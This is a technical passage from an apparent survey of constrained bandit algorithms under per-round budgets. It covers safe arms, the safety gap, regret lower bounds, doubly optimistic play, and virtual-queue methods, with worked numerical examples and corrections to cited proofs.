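In these problems, the best policy is a strict mixture whenever the arm with the highest reward costs more than the budget. Since costs are uniform, this happens with probability 1 − τ, so about eight problems in ten need a mixture at a budget of 0.2 and two in ten at 0.8. This makes the problems a more relevant test than the four-armed one, but it also adds another possible reason for the higher regret at tight budgets, because a learner that has to mix needs accurate cost estimates to get the proportions right. Pacchiano and colleagues plot the average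 regret over the ten problems, with a band of half a standard deviation on either side. They compare OPB with the best policy, not with another learning algorithm. The simulations are therefore a reasonable check that the method works, but weak evidence about how its regret depends on the gap.

### Choosing first and retreating afterwards

OPB removes the policies that might exceed the budget and then picks the most promising of the rest. A learner can instead pick the most promising policy first and then mix it with a safe one until the mixture fits the budget. Bollini and colleagues used this approach in a February 2026 paper that is mainly about replicability.

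A 2016 survey of 1,500 researchers found that more than 70 per cent had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's findings. Replicability for a bandit algorithm means that two runs on the same problem make the same decisions. The runs see different random rewards and costs but share the algorithm's internal random numbers. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the two runs choose the same policy in each round. Since the arm draws also use the shared random numbers, the two runs then pull the same arms.

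OPB would fail this test almost immediately. Its probabilities depend continuously on the averages, so two runs that estimate the cost of arm 3 at 0.80 and 0.81 play slightly different policies. Bollini and colleagues address this in two ways.

The first is rounding. The algorithm divides the interval from 0 to 1 into cells, shifts the grid by the same random amount in both runs, and replaces each average with the midpoint of its cell. Two averages that are close usually fall into the same cell. If the cells are 0.1 wide and the averages are 0.512 and 0.517, a boundary falls between the two averages with probability 0.005/0.1, or 5 per cent.

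The algorithm also updates its policy rarely, so the runs have few chances to diverge. It keeps the same estimates and policy until the number of pulls of some arm has doubled, which happens at most 60 times with three arms and a million rounds. Earlier replicable algorithms permanently discarded arms with low rewards. This is dangerous under a budget because the best mixture may include such an arm. In the running example, arm 2 earns much less than arm 3 but has a probability of 0.8 in the best policy.

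The version for soft constraints, DEBORA-S, is optimistic about costs as well as rewards. It uses the lower end of each cost interval to decide which policies might be affordable, then picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. With high probability, this set contains every feasible policy, including the best, so the learner needs neither a safe arm nor an enlarged reward bonus. In exchange it may exceed the budget. Up to logarithmic factors, both its regret and its positive violation are at most of order

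$$\frac{m K^2\sqrt{KT}}{\rho - 2\delta} ,$$

where *m* is the number of budgets and δ the permitted failure probability, which must be less than ρ/2.

For hard constraints, DEBORA-H starts from the policy that DEBORA-S would play. It computes that policy's pessimistic cost *P*, capped at 1. If *P* is above the budget, it plays the safe policy with probability

$$\sigma = \frac{P - \tau}{(P - \tau) + (\tau - c_1)}$$

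and the promising policy otherwise. This brings the pessimistic cost down to exactly τ. In the first round *P* is 1, so σ is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which again leaves one third for unfamiliar arms.

The text accompanying this formula describes the last term in the denominator as the safe policy's margin below the budget, but the formal definition of the symbol gives the safe policy's cost. An implementation that uses the cost can exceed the budget. With a budget of 0.4 and a safe arm that has a cost of 0.3, using the cost would give σ = 0.67 in the first round, and the policy could cost up to 0.53. Using the margin of 0.1 gives σ = 0.86 and a cost of at most 0.4.

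The two routes can lead to quite different exploration, because OPB accounts for the budget used up by each arm's uncertainty before it chooses a policy, while DEBORA-H does so only afterwards. With widths of 0.3 and correct averages, as before, OPB plays arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6. If DEBORA-H used the same widths, its optimistic costs would be 0 for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 3, so its initial policy would play arm 3 with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. Mixing in the safe arm would then give arms 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.67, 0.07 and 0.27. This policy happens to earn more in that round than OPB's, 0.41 against 0.38, but it tries arm 2 far less.

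The safety gap also affects the second route. The first choice meets the budget at the lower ends of the cost intervals, so its pessimistic cost exceeds the budget by at most twice its average interval width. The probability σ of retreating is therefore at most twice that width divided by the gap, and each retreat can lose up to 1 in reward. As a result, DEBORA-H's regret bound is of the same order as DEBORA-S's bound divided by the safety gap, plus a term that doesn't depend on T. The extra term probably reflects the early rounds, when the learner retreats so often that it collects little data on the arms it wants to try.

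Bollini and colleagues conclude that requiring replicability does little harm, because the regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$. But the constants are much larger. Their widths are similar to OPB's, but divided by a number that is proportional to ρ and shrinks with the number of arms and updates. For three arms, a million rounds, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, even an arm that the learner had pulled in every round would have a width of about 14, while costs range only from 0 to 1. Every pessimistic cost would stay at 1 for the whole run, and the learner would play arm 1 at least two thirds of the time. It could earn at most 0.43 per round and would lose at least 0.147. In a run of a billion rounds, an arm's width would fall below 1 only after about 450 million pulls. For now this seems to be a theoretical result rather than a practical method.

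### Thompson sampling under a per-round budget

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by randomising its estimates. In each round the learner draws a plausible mean for every arm from a distribution that reflects the data so far, then acts as if the draws were true. An arm whose mean is still uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so the learner tries it.

With a per-round budget, a learner can randomise rewards in this way but not costs. Suppose the learner's average cost for arm 3 is exactly right, and it draws a cost from a distribution centred on that average. About half the draws will be too low, and each of these can lead to a policy that exceeds the budget. If the draw is 0.7, the learner plays arm 3 with probability 0.25 and has an expected cost of 0.425. A learner with a hard constraint must therefore keep using upper bounds for costs. The random rewards would then need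 a wider spread than usual, for the same reason that OPB needs a larger $\alpha_r$. With the usual spread, they would too rarely be high enough to make up for the budget left unused because of caution about costs.

Pacchiano and colleagues compare their work with one algorithm of this type, Safe-LTS, which Moradipari and others proposed in 2019 for linear bandits. Safe-LTS limits the mean cost of every action taken, not just the policy's mean cost. It also assumes a convex set of actions that includes a safe action with cost zero, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between separate arms. Its regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}/\tau$ for actions described by *d* numbers. Pacchiano and colleagues' method for limiting the mean cost of every action uses upper confidence bounds and has a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T}(1 - r_1)/(\tau - c_1)$. The extra $\sqrt{d}$ in the Safe-LTS bound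 is typical of the best known bounds for Thompson sampling in linear problems without costs.

In their simulations the confidence-bound method also had lower regret, while staying within the budget. This held in 3, 5 and 10 dimensions at budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and on randomly generated problems in 5 and 10 dimensions where the actions filled a ball. Thompson sampling is simpler to compute because the learner doesn't have to search for the most favourable plausible rewards. It can still be hard to run exactly, and Moradipari and colleagues had to use several approximations in their own experiments.

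## What safety costs: the safety gap and the lower bounds

OPB can't start without a safe arm, and its regret bound grows as that arm's cost approaches the budget. A better algorithm might avoid either problem, so we need lower bounds that apply to every algorithm.

### Why the learner needs a safe arm

A small example proves that the learner needs prior information about costs. Suppose there are three arms and a budget of 0.4, and the learner knows only that at least one arm is within the budget. One arm may cost exactly 0.4 and the other two 1. The only feasible policy is then to always play the 0.4 arm, but the learner can't tell which one it is. Playing all three with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.8, which is over the budget. If the learner instead commits to one arm chosen uniformly at random, it is right a third of the time, and no other way of guessing does better when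 the 0.4 arm is the one it is least likely to pick.

The safe arm also has to cost strictly less than the budget. If it costs exactly the budget of 0.4, then giving an untried arm any probability *p* could raise the expected cost to 0.4 + 0.6*p*. The learner could never try anything else, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. Similarly, under a hard constraint, a company that only just meets its limit on opt-outs can't test a new kind of notification. Bollini and colleagues say this margin below the budget guarantees a minimum of exploration in the first rounds.

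A known safe policy works just as well as a safe arm, and with several budgets it may be the only option.

### How a small gap slows exploration

In general, the cap on an untried arm's probability, which was one third in the running example, is

$$\frac{\tau - c_1}{1 - c_1} .$$

In the following table, the budget stays at 0.4 and the cost of arm 1 rises, which reduces the safety gap. The last column gives the approximate number of rounds before OPB's cost test would let the learner play arm 2 alone. It assumes a run of a million rounds with a total failure probability of 0.05, in which arm 2 always gets all the available probability and its average cost stays at 0.3.

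| Safety gap | Cost of arm 1 | Highest probability of an untried arm | Rounds for 100 observations at that probability | Rounds until arm 2 passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 300 | 5,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.048 | 2,100 | 15,000 |
| 0.003 | 0.397 | 0.005 | 20,100 | 114,000 |

In every row, arm 2 has the same cost and the learner needs about 3,860 observations of it. The rows differ in how often the learner may collect one. With a gap of 0.003, it has to play arm 1 in about 199 of every 200 rounds at the start.

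Prior knowledge about the other arms also helps. For example, if the learner knows that no arm costs more than 0.5, the cap for a gap of 0.03 rises from 0.048 to 0.03/0.13, or 0.23.

### A lower bound that contains the gap

The table shows that one particular method slows down. To show that every method must, Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) prove a minimax lower bound, which is a loss that each algorithm suffers in at least one problem. Let

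$$B = \max\left(\frac{\sqrt{(K-1)T}}{27},\ \frac{1 - r_1}{21(\tau - c_1)^2}\right) .$$

If $T$ is at least $K - 1$ and at least $168eB/(1 - r_1)$, then every algorithm that stays within the budget has regret at least $B$ on some problem with this safe arm and this budget. The theorem doesn't repeat the condition that the algorithm stays within the budget, but it is needed because exceeding the budget can make regret negative.

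The term with $\sqrt{(K-1)T}$ is the standard lower bound for bandits without costs. It applies here because the budget has no effect when no arm's cost exceeds it. The other term comes from two problems that differ in the cost of one arm. In what follows, *G* is the safety gap and Δ is $(1 - r_1)/7$. The numbers below are for a budget of 0.4, a safety gap of 0.03 and a safe arm with reward 0.2, so Δ is 0.114.

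| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost in problem A | Mean cost in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $r_1$ = 0.2 | τ − G = 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Rich | 1 | τ + 2G = 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Poor | $r_1$ − Δ = 0.086 | τ − G = 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Doubtful | $r_1$ + 3Δ = 0.543 | τ + 2G = 0.46 | τ − G = 0.37 |

In problem A, the doubtful arm costs as much as the rich arm and earns 4Δ less, so every pull loses 0.457. The best policy plays the safe arm with probability 2/3 and the rich arm with probability 1/3. In problem B, the doubtful arm costs the same as the safe arm and earns 3Δ more, so it should replace the safe arm completely.

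The proof supposes that some algorithm keeps its regret below *B* in both problems and derives a contradiction.

1. In problem A, a feasible policy gives the two expensive arms a total probability of at most 1/3. If the safe arm gets less than half, the poor arm must get at least 1/6, which loses at least Δ/6 per round. An algorithm with low regret must therefore give the safe arm at least half the total probability in most runs. With T as large as the theorem requires, the chance of this is at least 1/2.
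2. In problem B, giving the safe arm half the total probability loses at least 3Δ/2 per round. An algorithm with low regret can do this with probability at most 1/(4e), or about 0.09.
3. The algorithm therefore has to behave differently in the two problems, and only pulls of the doubtful arm can tell it which one it faces.

The next step is the change of measure, which relates the probability of an event in one problem to its probability in the other. It uses the relative entropy, a measure of how much evidence an observation gives, on average, for one distribution over another. If observed costs are normal with variance 1, and the two possible means are 3*G* apart, one pull of the doubtful arm provides $(3G)^2/2$. To move the probability of the behaviour in steps 1 and 2 from at least 1/2 to at most 1/(4e), the pulls must provide at least 1/2 in total. If *N* is the number of pulls of the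 doubtful arm in problem A, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\cdot\frac{9G^2}{2} \ \ge\ \frac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[N] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{9G^2} .$$

Each of these pulls adds 4Δ to the regret, so the regret in problem A is at least $4\Delta/(9G^2)$, or $(1 - r_1)/(15.75\,G^2)$. This is more than *B* allows, which gives the contradiction. With a gap of 0.03, the algorithm has to pull the doubtful arm about 123 times, and its regret is about 56. With a gap of 0.003, it needs about 12,300 pulls, and its regret is about 5,600.

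The printed proof uses $2G^2$ for the evidence from one pull, which is too small for means that are 3*G* apart. It also counts a loss of only 4Δ/3 per pull. These errors have opposite effects, and the corrected argument still supports the constant 21. The theorem also omits two restrictions that the construction needs. $r_1$ must be at least 1/8, or the poor arm would have a negative reward, and τ + 2*G* must be at most 1.

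### What the lower bound is worth

For a safe arm with reward 0.2, the gap term is 0.42 when the gap is 0.3, 42 when it is 0.03 and 4,233 when it is 0.003. But the theorem requires T to be at least $168eB/(1 - r_1)$, so however large this term is, the theorem cannot establish an average loss above $(1 - r_1)/457$ per round, which is less than 0.002 here.

The bound is useful for showing how regret grows with $T$. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the gap shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the safe arm's reward is at most 1/2, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$, so learning fails. They also consider a gap that shrinks more slowly. Leaving out the number of arms, suppose it is $T^{-3/8}$, which is 0.001 for a run of a hundred million rounds. The budget still makes learning harder, because the regret is at least of order $T^{3/4}$, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm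 without a budget achieves $\sqrt{T}$. With three arms and the same safe arm, the two terms of the bound are about 38,000 and 524.

OPB's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}/G$ when $r_1$ is fixed, which doesn't match this lower bound. In the upper bound, the gap divides $\sqrt{T}$, so a small gap makes the bound larger throughout the run. In the lower bound, $1/G^2$ is a separate term that doesn't depend on $T$. Ignoring constants and the number of arms, the two bounds agree when $T$ is about $1/G^2$. The ratio between them then grows until $T$ reaches $1/G^4$, and stays at $1/G$ from there. For a gap of 0.03, they agree at about 1,100 rounds and differ by a factor of 33 from about 1.2 million rounds onwards. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the quadratic dependence on the gap in their lower bound is the best possible.

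### Is the upper bound tight?

In February 2026, Bollini and colleagues wrote as if the question were settled. They called regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ divided by the margin "tight", and later described dividing by the margin as provably necessary. Both times they cited *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), by Stradi, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti.

That work concerns a different problem, in which the learner plays a constrained Markov decision process in episodes. An adversary may change the losses (the counterpart of rewards) arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs come from a fixed distribution. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives the lower bound from that work as order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$, where ρ is the Slater margin, the largest amount by which any policy can stay below all the cost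 limits. It lists the same rate for Genalti and colleagues' (2025) work on bandits with adversarial losses. For OPB, where rewards come from fixed distributions, it lists only the weaker bound by Pacchiano and colleagues.

A lower bound for a harder problem carries over to an easier one only if the hard cases in its proof are also instances of the easier problem. The citation alone therefore doesn't establish the bound for fixed reward distributions, but a short argument with two arms gives the same rate there.

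Suppose the safe arm has reward $r_1$ and gap $G$, and a new arm has reward 1. The new arm costs either $\tau$ or $\tau + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$. As before, observed costs are normal with variance 1.

1. If the new arm costs τ + ε, a feasible policy must play the safe arm with probability at least ε/(G + ε). Under a hard constraint, the learner has to do this in every round, in at least 95 per cent of runs, say.
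2. One pull of the new arm provides evidence of ε²/2, so even T pulls provide only 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, which turns relative entropy into a limit on differences in probability, no event can then be more than 0.5 likelier in one case than in the other.
3. If the new arm costs exactly τ, the learner therefore still plays the safe arm with at least this probability in every round, in at least 45 per cent of runs. The best policy is now to play the new arm alone, so the caution is wasted and loses $(1 - r_1)\,\varepsilon/(G + \varepsilon)$ per round.

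No policy exceeds the budget when the new arm costs τ, so regret can't be negative in the other runs. The expected regret is therefore at least

$$0.45\,(1 - r_1)\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{G + 1/\sqrt{T}} .$$

Once the gap is larger than $1/\sqrt{T}$, this is of order $(1 - r_1)\sqrt{T}/G$. The table below compares the two lower bounds for ten million rounds and a safe arm with reward 0.2. The middle column assumes three arms. Adding a third arm that duplicates the safe arm would not change the two-arm argument.

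| Safety gap | Bound by Pacchiano and colleagues | Bound from the two-arm argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 166 | 3,800 |
| 0.03 | 166 | 37,600 |
| 0.003 | 4,233 | 343,000 |

So Bollini and colleagues are right about the rate, and it holds for this bandit problem too. In the worst case, a small gap adds regret throughout the run, because the learner can never be sure that an arm close to the budget isn't slightly over it. This also answers most of the question that Pacchiano and colleagues left open. A term in the lower bound that doesn't depend on $T$ can't grow faster than $1/G^2$ if the bound has to hold from about $1/G^2$ rounds, since regret can't exceed the number of rounds. In longer runs, $\sqrt{T}/G$ is the larger bound and has the same dependence on the gap as OPB's guarantee.

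The two-arm argument doesn't show how the number of arms combines with the gap, so it leaves open whether the factor of $\sqrt{K}$ in OPB's bound is necessary. The constants in the upper and lower bounds also differ widely. With a gap of 0.3, three arms and a failure probability of 0.05, OPB's proof gives an upper bound on regret of about 1.36 million over the same ten million rounds, while the lower bound is 3,800.

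The argument depends on the best policy spending the whole budget. If the new arm cost 0.3 with a budget of 0.4, the learner could eventually establish that the arm was within budget and stop playing the safe arm. Zuo and Stradi mention that Amani and others (2019) obtained sharper bounds for limits on individual actions when the best action has a known margin. A best policy that is a strict mixture, as in the running example, normally has no such margin.

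### Replacing the safe arm with a safer one

In the two-arm argument, no arm has a lower cost than the safe arm, but in other problems one might. If arm 1 in the running example had a cost of 0.397, its gap would be only 0.003, but arm 2 would be 0.1 below the budget. Once the learner had established this, it could use arm 2 to offset the cost of arm 3, and arm 1's distance from the budget would no longer matter.

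Zuo and Stradi work out what this is worth in constrained Markov decision processes with adversarial losses. They distinguish the margin *d* of the policy that the learner knows at the start from the Slater margin ρ, which the learner doesn't know. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a large margin. It uses optimistic estimates to choose candidates and mixes each one with the known policy, much as DEBORA-H does. With high probability it finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 within about 1/(*d*ρ) episodes. This policy then replaces the original one as the fallback while the algorithm minimises losses. Up to logarithmic factors, and leaving out the size of the process, the regret is of order

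$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho} .$$

Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm that stays within the limits, so no safe algorithm can improve the dependence on *T*, *d* or *ρ*.

A rough calculation explains the second term. The learner needs about 1/ρ² observations to distinguish a policy that is ρ below the limit from one that is ρ above it. Until it has them, it may give the candidate a probability of at most *d*/(*d* + ρ), which is about *d*/ρ when *d* is small. Collecting the observations therefore takes about 1/(*d*ρ) episodes. If *d* = ρ, this becomes the $1/d^2$ of Pacchiano and colleagues, whose hard problems contain no arm with a lower cost than the safe one.

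With *d* = 0.003 and ρ = 0.1, as in the altered running example, the term 1/(*d*ρ) is about 3,300. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ is 10,000, so the total is about 13,300 before constants, compared with about 333,000 for $\sqrt{T}/d$. These upper bounds also apply to the bandit problem, up to constants, because a bandit is a process with one decision per episode and an adversary can draw the losses from a fixed distribution. A very small initial gap therefore has a lasting effect only if no safer policy exists.

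The same work corrects an earlier estimate of the cost of safety. Stradi and his co-authors had analysed an algorithm called S-OPS, which retreats to the known policy by the same mixing rule as DEBORA-H, and they obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T}/d^2$ for margins below 1. Let λ be the probability of retreating and *e* the amount by which the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the limit. With one constraint, the mixing rule implies

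$$\lambda\, d = (1 - \lambda)\, e .$$

The earlier analysis did not use the factor 1 − λ, the probability of playing the candidate. A learner that rarely plays a candidate gets little data on it, so *e* can stay large for a long time. But the retreats depend only on the product (1 − λ)*e*, which is small when the learner rarely plays the candidate. Zuo and Stradi show that the sum of this product over all episodes grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the value of *d*, apart from a term that doesn't grow with T. Dividing by *d* once then gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}/d$.

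A learner that knows no safe policy has to break the limits while it looks for one. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* includes an algorithm for this case, CV-OPS, which estimates a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 and then passes it to S-OPS. According to Zuo and Stradi, CV-OPS's total violation is of order $1/\rho^4$, which doesn't grow with T.

### When the safe arm's cost is unknown

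If the learner knows that arm 1 is within the budget but not by how much, it can't work out how often it may try other arms. Pacchiano and colleagues have it begin by playing only arm 1, until it has a cautious estimate of this gap that is still at least half the true value.

To see how long this takes, let $\hat G$ be the budget minus the average cost observed so far, and let β be the confidence width. The true gap *G* lies between $\hat G - \beta$ and $\hat G + \beta$, so the lower end is at least half the true gap once $\hat G$ reaches 3β. This can't happen until β has fallen to *G*/2, and it must have happened by the time β has fallen to *G*/4. After *n* pulls, β is $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$, so the warm-up lasts between

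$$\frac{8\log(1/\delta)}{G^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{G^2}$$

rounds. For a run of a million rounds, the learner might set δ to 1/T², so that even after a check in every round the chance of an error stays at around one in a million. Then log(1/δ) is 27.6, and a gap of 0.3 gives a warm-up of between 2,456 and 9,824 rounds. The running example loses 0.38 in each of them, or between about 930 and 3,730 in total, which is modest for a million rounds. With a gap of 0.03, the warm-up takes between 246,000 and 982,000 rounds and could use up nearly the whole run. With a gap of 0.003 it would need at least 24 million. With the narrower width from Hoeffding's inequality, all these figures would be a quarter as large.

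The learner's caution also adds to its regret after the warm-up. If it estimates the gap as 0.15 instead of 0.3, it must treat arm 1's cost as 0.25, and the highest probability it can give an untried arm falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The multiplier on the reward bonus rises from 6.33 to 11.67, even if the learner knows arm 1's reward. This roughly doubles OPB's regret bound but doesn't change its rate. The warm-up doesn't change the rate either, because its loss is of order $1/G^2$, which, ignoring logarithmic factors, is no larger than $\sqrt{T}/G$ once the run is longer than $1/G^2$ rounds.

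In many applications the learner can shorten or skip the warm-up. Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound on the safe policy's cost, and they measure the margin from that bound. A company that is certain its current notifications lose at most 20 per cent of customers can start at once with a gap of 0.2, which lets it play an untried arm with probability 0.25. If it has reliable records of ten thousand past notifications, it has in effect already done the warm-up for a gap of 0.3.

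## Algorithms that allow some violation

The need for a safe arm and the division by the safety gap both come from requiring a feasible policy in every round. Under a soft constraint a learner can avoid both, but it will exceed the budget in some rounds.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, give two reasons for accepting some violation. First, harm often rises gradually with the cost, so a patient whose liver score drops slightly more than the agreed limit is hardly worse off than one just within it. Second, a limit on expected cost already allows some bad outcomes, and a slightly higher mean makes them only slightly more common. Both are good reasons to tolerate small excesses, but they are less convincing for large ones at the start of a run, or for a budget set by law.

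### Optimism about costs as well as rewards

OPB uses the upper end of each cost interval. A doubly optimistic learner uses the lower end, $\ell^c_a = \hat c_a - \beta_a$, together with the upper end of each reward interval, $u^r_a = \hat r_a + \beta_a$. In each round it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi_a u^r_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi_a \ell^c_a \le \tau ,$$

and draws an arm from the solution. It treats an untried arm as having reward 1 and cost 0, so it can play the arm with probability 1 straight away.

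This can lead to large violations early on. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a total failure probability of 0.05, if the observed average cost of arm 3 stays at its true value of 0.8, the lower end of its interval rises above 0.4 only after about 184 pulls. Until then the learner may play arm 3 alone, at twice the budget, for a total violation of about 73.

The excess shrinks as the intervals narrow. In the earlier example, with 8,000 pulls of arm 2 and 2,000 of arm 3, the two methods compare as follows.

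| Method | Probability of arm 3 | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPB | 0.07 | 0.335 | 0.528 |
| Best policy | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.580 |
| Doubly optimistic | 0.37 | 0.483 | 0.646 |

Both learners have found the right arms, but OPB plays arm 3 too rarely and the doubly optimistic learner plays it too often.

The proof is shorter than OPB's. Suppose every interval contains its true mean, and let $W_t = \sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\beta_a$ be the average width under the policy in round *t*.

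1. The best policy π* always passes the cost test, because $\sum_a \pi^*_a \ell^c_a \le \sum_a \pi^*_a c_a \le \tau$.
2. The learner could therefore have chosen π*, so the optimistic reward of its actual choice is at least $\sum_a \pi^*_a u^r_a$, which is at least $r^*$.
3. An upper end exceeds the true reward by at most two widths, so the regret of the round is at most $2W_t$.
4. A lower end falls short of the true cost by at most two widths, so the policy exceeds the budget by at most $2W_t$.

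Adding up the widths as for OPB gives the same bound for regret and for positive violation:

$$2\Bigl(2\sqrt{2KT\log\tfrac{4KT}{\delta}} + 4\sqrt{T\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}\,\log\tfrac{4KT}{\delta}}\Bigr).$$

This is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on a safety gap. Some feasible policy must exist, but the learner doesn't need a safe arm. OPB needed a larger reward bonus because its cost test could exclude the best policy, and step 1 removes that problem.

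After a million rounds in the running example, the doubly optimistic bound is 0.11 per round for both regret and violation, while OPB's regret bound is 0.41 per round. If arm 1 had a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.3, OPB's bound would rise to about 3.1, and the doubly optimistic bound would stay the same.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta proved this kind of result for constrained Markov decision processes in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, is also optimistic about the unknown transitions between states. With one state and one step per episode, the leading term of their bound reduces to $\sqrt{KT}$. They credit Agrawal and Devanur with the bandit form of the idea, but their own guarantee is stronger because it counts only the positive part of each round's regret and violation. Bollini and colleagues' replicable algorithm for soft constraints, DEBORA-S, uses the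 same double optimism with rounded estimates.

### Why some violation or regret remains

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make both regret and violation grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ on every problem. This holds even for problems where every alternative to the best choice is clearly worse or clearly over budget, because it is hard to find the exact point at which the budget runs out.

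In the running example, that means finding the exact proportions of arms 2 and 3. Suppose the learner can't tell whether arm 3 costs 0.795 or 0.805. After 10,000 rounds it has pulled arm 3 about 2,000 times, and with costs of 0 or 1 the standard error of its average is 0.009, about as large as the difference. If it plays arm 3 with probability 0.2 throughout, it loses about 8 in reward if the lower cost is true, and exceeds the budget by a total of 10 if the higher cost is true. Any other probability does better in one case and worse in the other. In a run a hundred times longer, the learner can detect a difference a tenth as large, so the two totals grow to about 80 and 100.

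Doubly optimistic play favours reward in this trade-off. Once the learner has found the right arms, it tends to give arm 3 slightly too much probability, so most of the remaining error is budget violation.

Chen and colleagues compared their doubly optimistic algorithm, DOSLB, with Safe-LTS on a two-dimensional linear problem with one unknown limit. Over 10,000 rounds, averaged over 30 runs, Safe-LTS had a regret of more than 7,000, when the best action would have earned 20,000. DOSLB earned more than the best feasible action, but its signed violation was about 800, an average of 0.08 per round, or 16 per cent over the limit of 0.5. They describe the violation as well controlled, which is fair for customer opt-outs but less so for a dose limit. The comparison uses only one problem, and the safe action given to Safe-LTS earned nothing.

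DOSLB is hard to compute for linear problems. The version in these simulations solves $(2d)^{U+1}$ convex programs in each round, where *d* is the dimension and *U* the number of unknown limits, so ten dimensions and three unknown limits require 160,000 programs. For separate arms with a single budget, checking pairs of arms is enough.

### Why a fixed price fails

Another way to simplify the computation is to penalise cost instead of solving the constrained problem. In each round, the learner pulls the arm with the highest estimated value of $r_a - \lambda_t c_a$, where $\lambda_t$ is the penalty per unit of cost. It raises the penalty if it incurs a cost above $\tau$ and lowers it if the cost is below $\tau$.

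Finding the right price, λ* = 0.8, and keeping it is not enough to determine the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, because arms 2 and 3 tie at that price. The learner plays only arm 3 at a price of 0.799 and only arm 2 at 0.801. A tiny error in an estimated reward also makes it play only one of the two arms.

The price therefore has to keep moving. Let $C_t$ be the cost in round *t* and η the step size:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(C_t - \tau)\}.$$

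Suppose for now that the learner knows the means, that each pull costs exactly the arm's mean cost, and that η = 0.1. The price starts at zero. The learner plays arm 3 for 20 rounds, and each pull raises the price by 0.04. When the price reaches 0.8, the arms tie. If the learner breaks ties in favour of arm 2, the price then moves as follows.

| Round | Price | Arm played | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
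| 21 | 0.80 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 22 | 0.79 | 3 | +0.04 |
| 23 | 0.83 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 24 | 0.82 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 26 | 0.80 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 27 | 0.79 | 3 | +0.04 |

From round 22 on, the learner repeats one pull of arm 3 and four of arm 2, so it matches the mixture only on average over time. The signed violation stays near 8, which built up in the 20 opening rounds, but the positive violation grows by 0.08 per round, as it did for the fixed block of pulls.

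A better rule for changing the price can't fix this. Regret and positive violation add up to 0.08 in a round of arm 2, to 0.08 in a round of arm 3 (−0.32 + 0.40) and to 0.38 in a round of arm 1. So for any learner that plays one arm with certainty in each round,

$$\text{regret} + \text{positive violation} \ \ge\ 0.08\,T .$$

At least one of the two must grow in proportion to T. Where safety is critical, Chen and colleagues consider alternating between safe and unsafe choices unacceptable.

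### How the virtual queue works

The size of the price steps matters too. With a step of η = 0.01, the example learner plays arm 3 for the first 200 rounds before the price reaches the right level, for a violation of 80. A very large step lowers the reward instead. With η = 10, one pull of arm 3 raises the price from 0 to 4, and the learner then plays arm 1 and arm 2, which brings the price back to 0. This cycle costs exactly 0.4 per round on average but earns only 0.533.

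Noise makes large steps risky well before that. With a step of 1, two costs of 1 in a row raise the price from 0.8 to 2.0, and the learner plays arm 1 whenever the price is above 1.5. Small steps average out this noise.

A virtual queue, an idea from the control of communication networks, makes the trade-off precise. The queue is a running total of overspending that can't fall below zero:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ Q_t + C_t - \tau\}, \qquad Q_1 = 0 .$$

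The learner pulls the arm that maximises $V r_a - Q_t c_a$ for some weight $V$, so the multiplier on the cost is $Q_t/V$. This is the same method as before with a step size of $1/V$. If the learner knows the means, a short argument bounds its expected regret.

1. Costs and the budget lie between 0 and 1, so $\tfrac12 Q_{t+1}^2 \le \tfrac12 Q_t^2 + Q_t(C_t - \tau) + \tfrac12$.
2. The arm pulled, $a_t$, scores at least as well as the best policy, which doesn't exceed the budget. Therefore $V r_{a_t} - Q_t(c_{a_t} - \tau) \ge V r^*$.
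3. Combining the two, $V(r^* - r_{a_t})$ is at most ½ minus the expected change in $\tfrac12 Q_t^2$.
4. Over T rounds these changes add up to at least zero, because the queue starts empty. Expected regret is therefore at most $T/(2V)$.

To limit the violation, the argument compares the learner with a policy that costs τ − ρ, where ρ is the Slater margin. The learner doesn't need to know this policy, but it has to exist. If $r_s$ is its reward, the arm pulled satisfies

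$$Q_t(c_{a_t} - \tau) \ \le\ V(r_{a_t} - r_s) - \rho\, Q_t \ \le\ V - \rho\, Q_t .$$

Once the queue exceeds V/ρ, the expected cost must be below the budget, so the queue tends to shrink. The signed violation never exceeds the queue, so it is roughly at most V/ρ.

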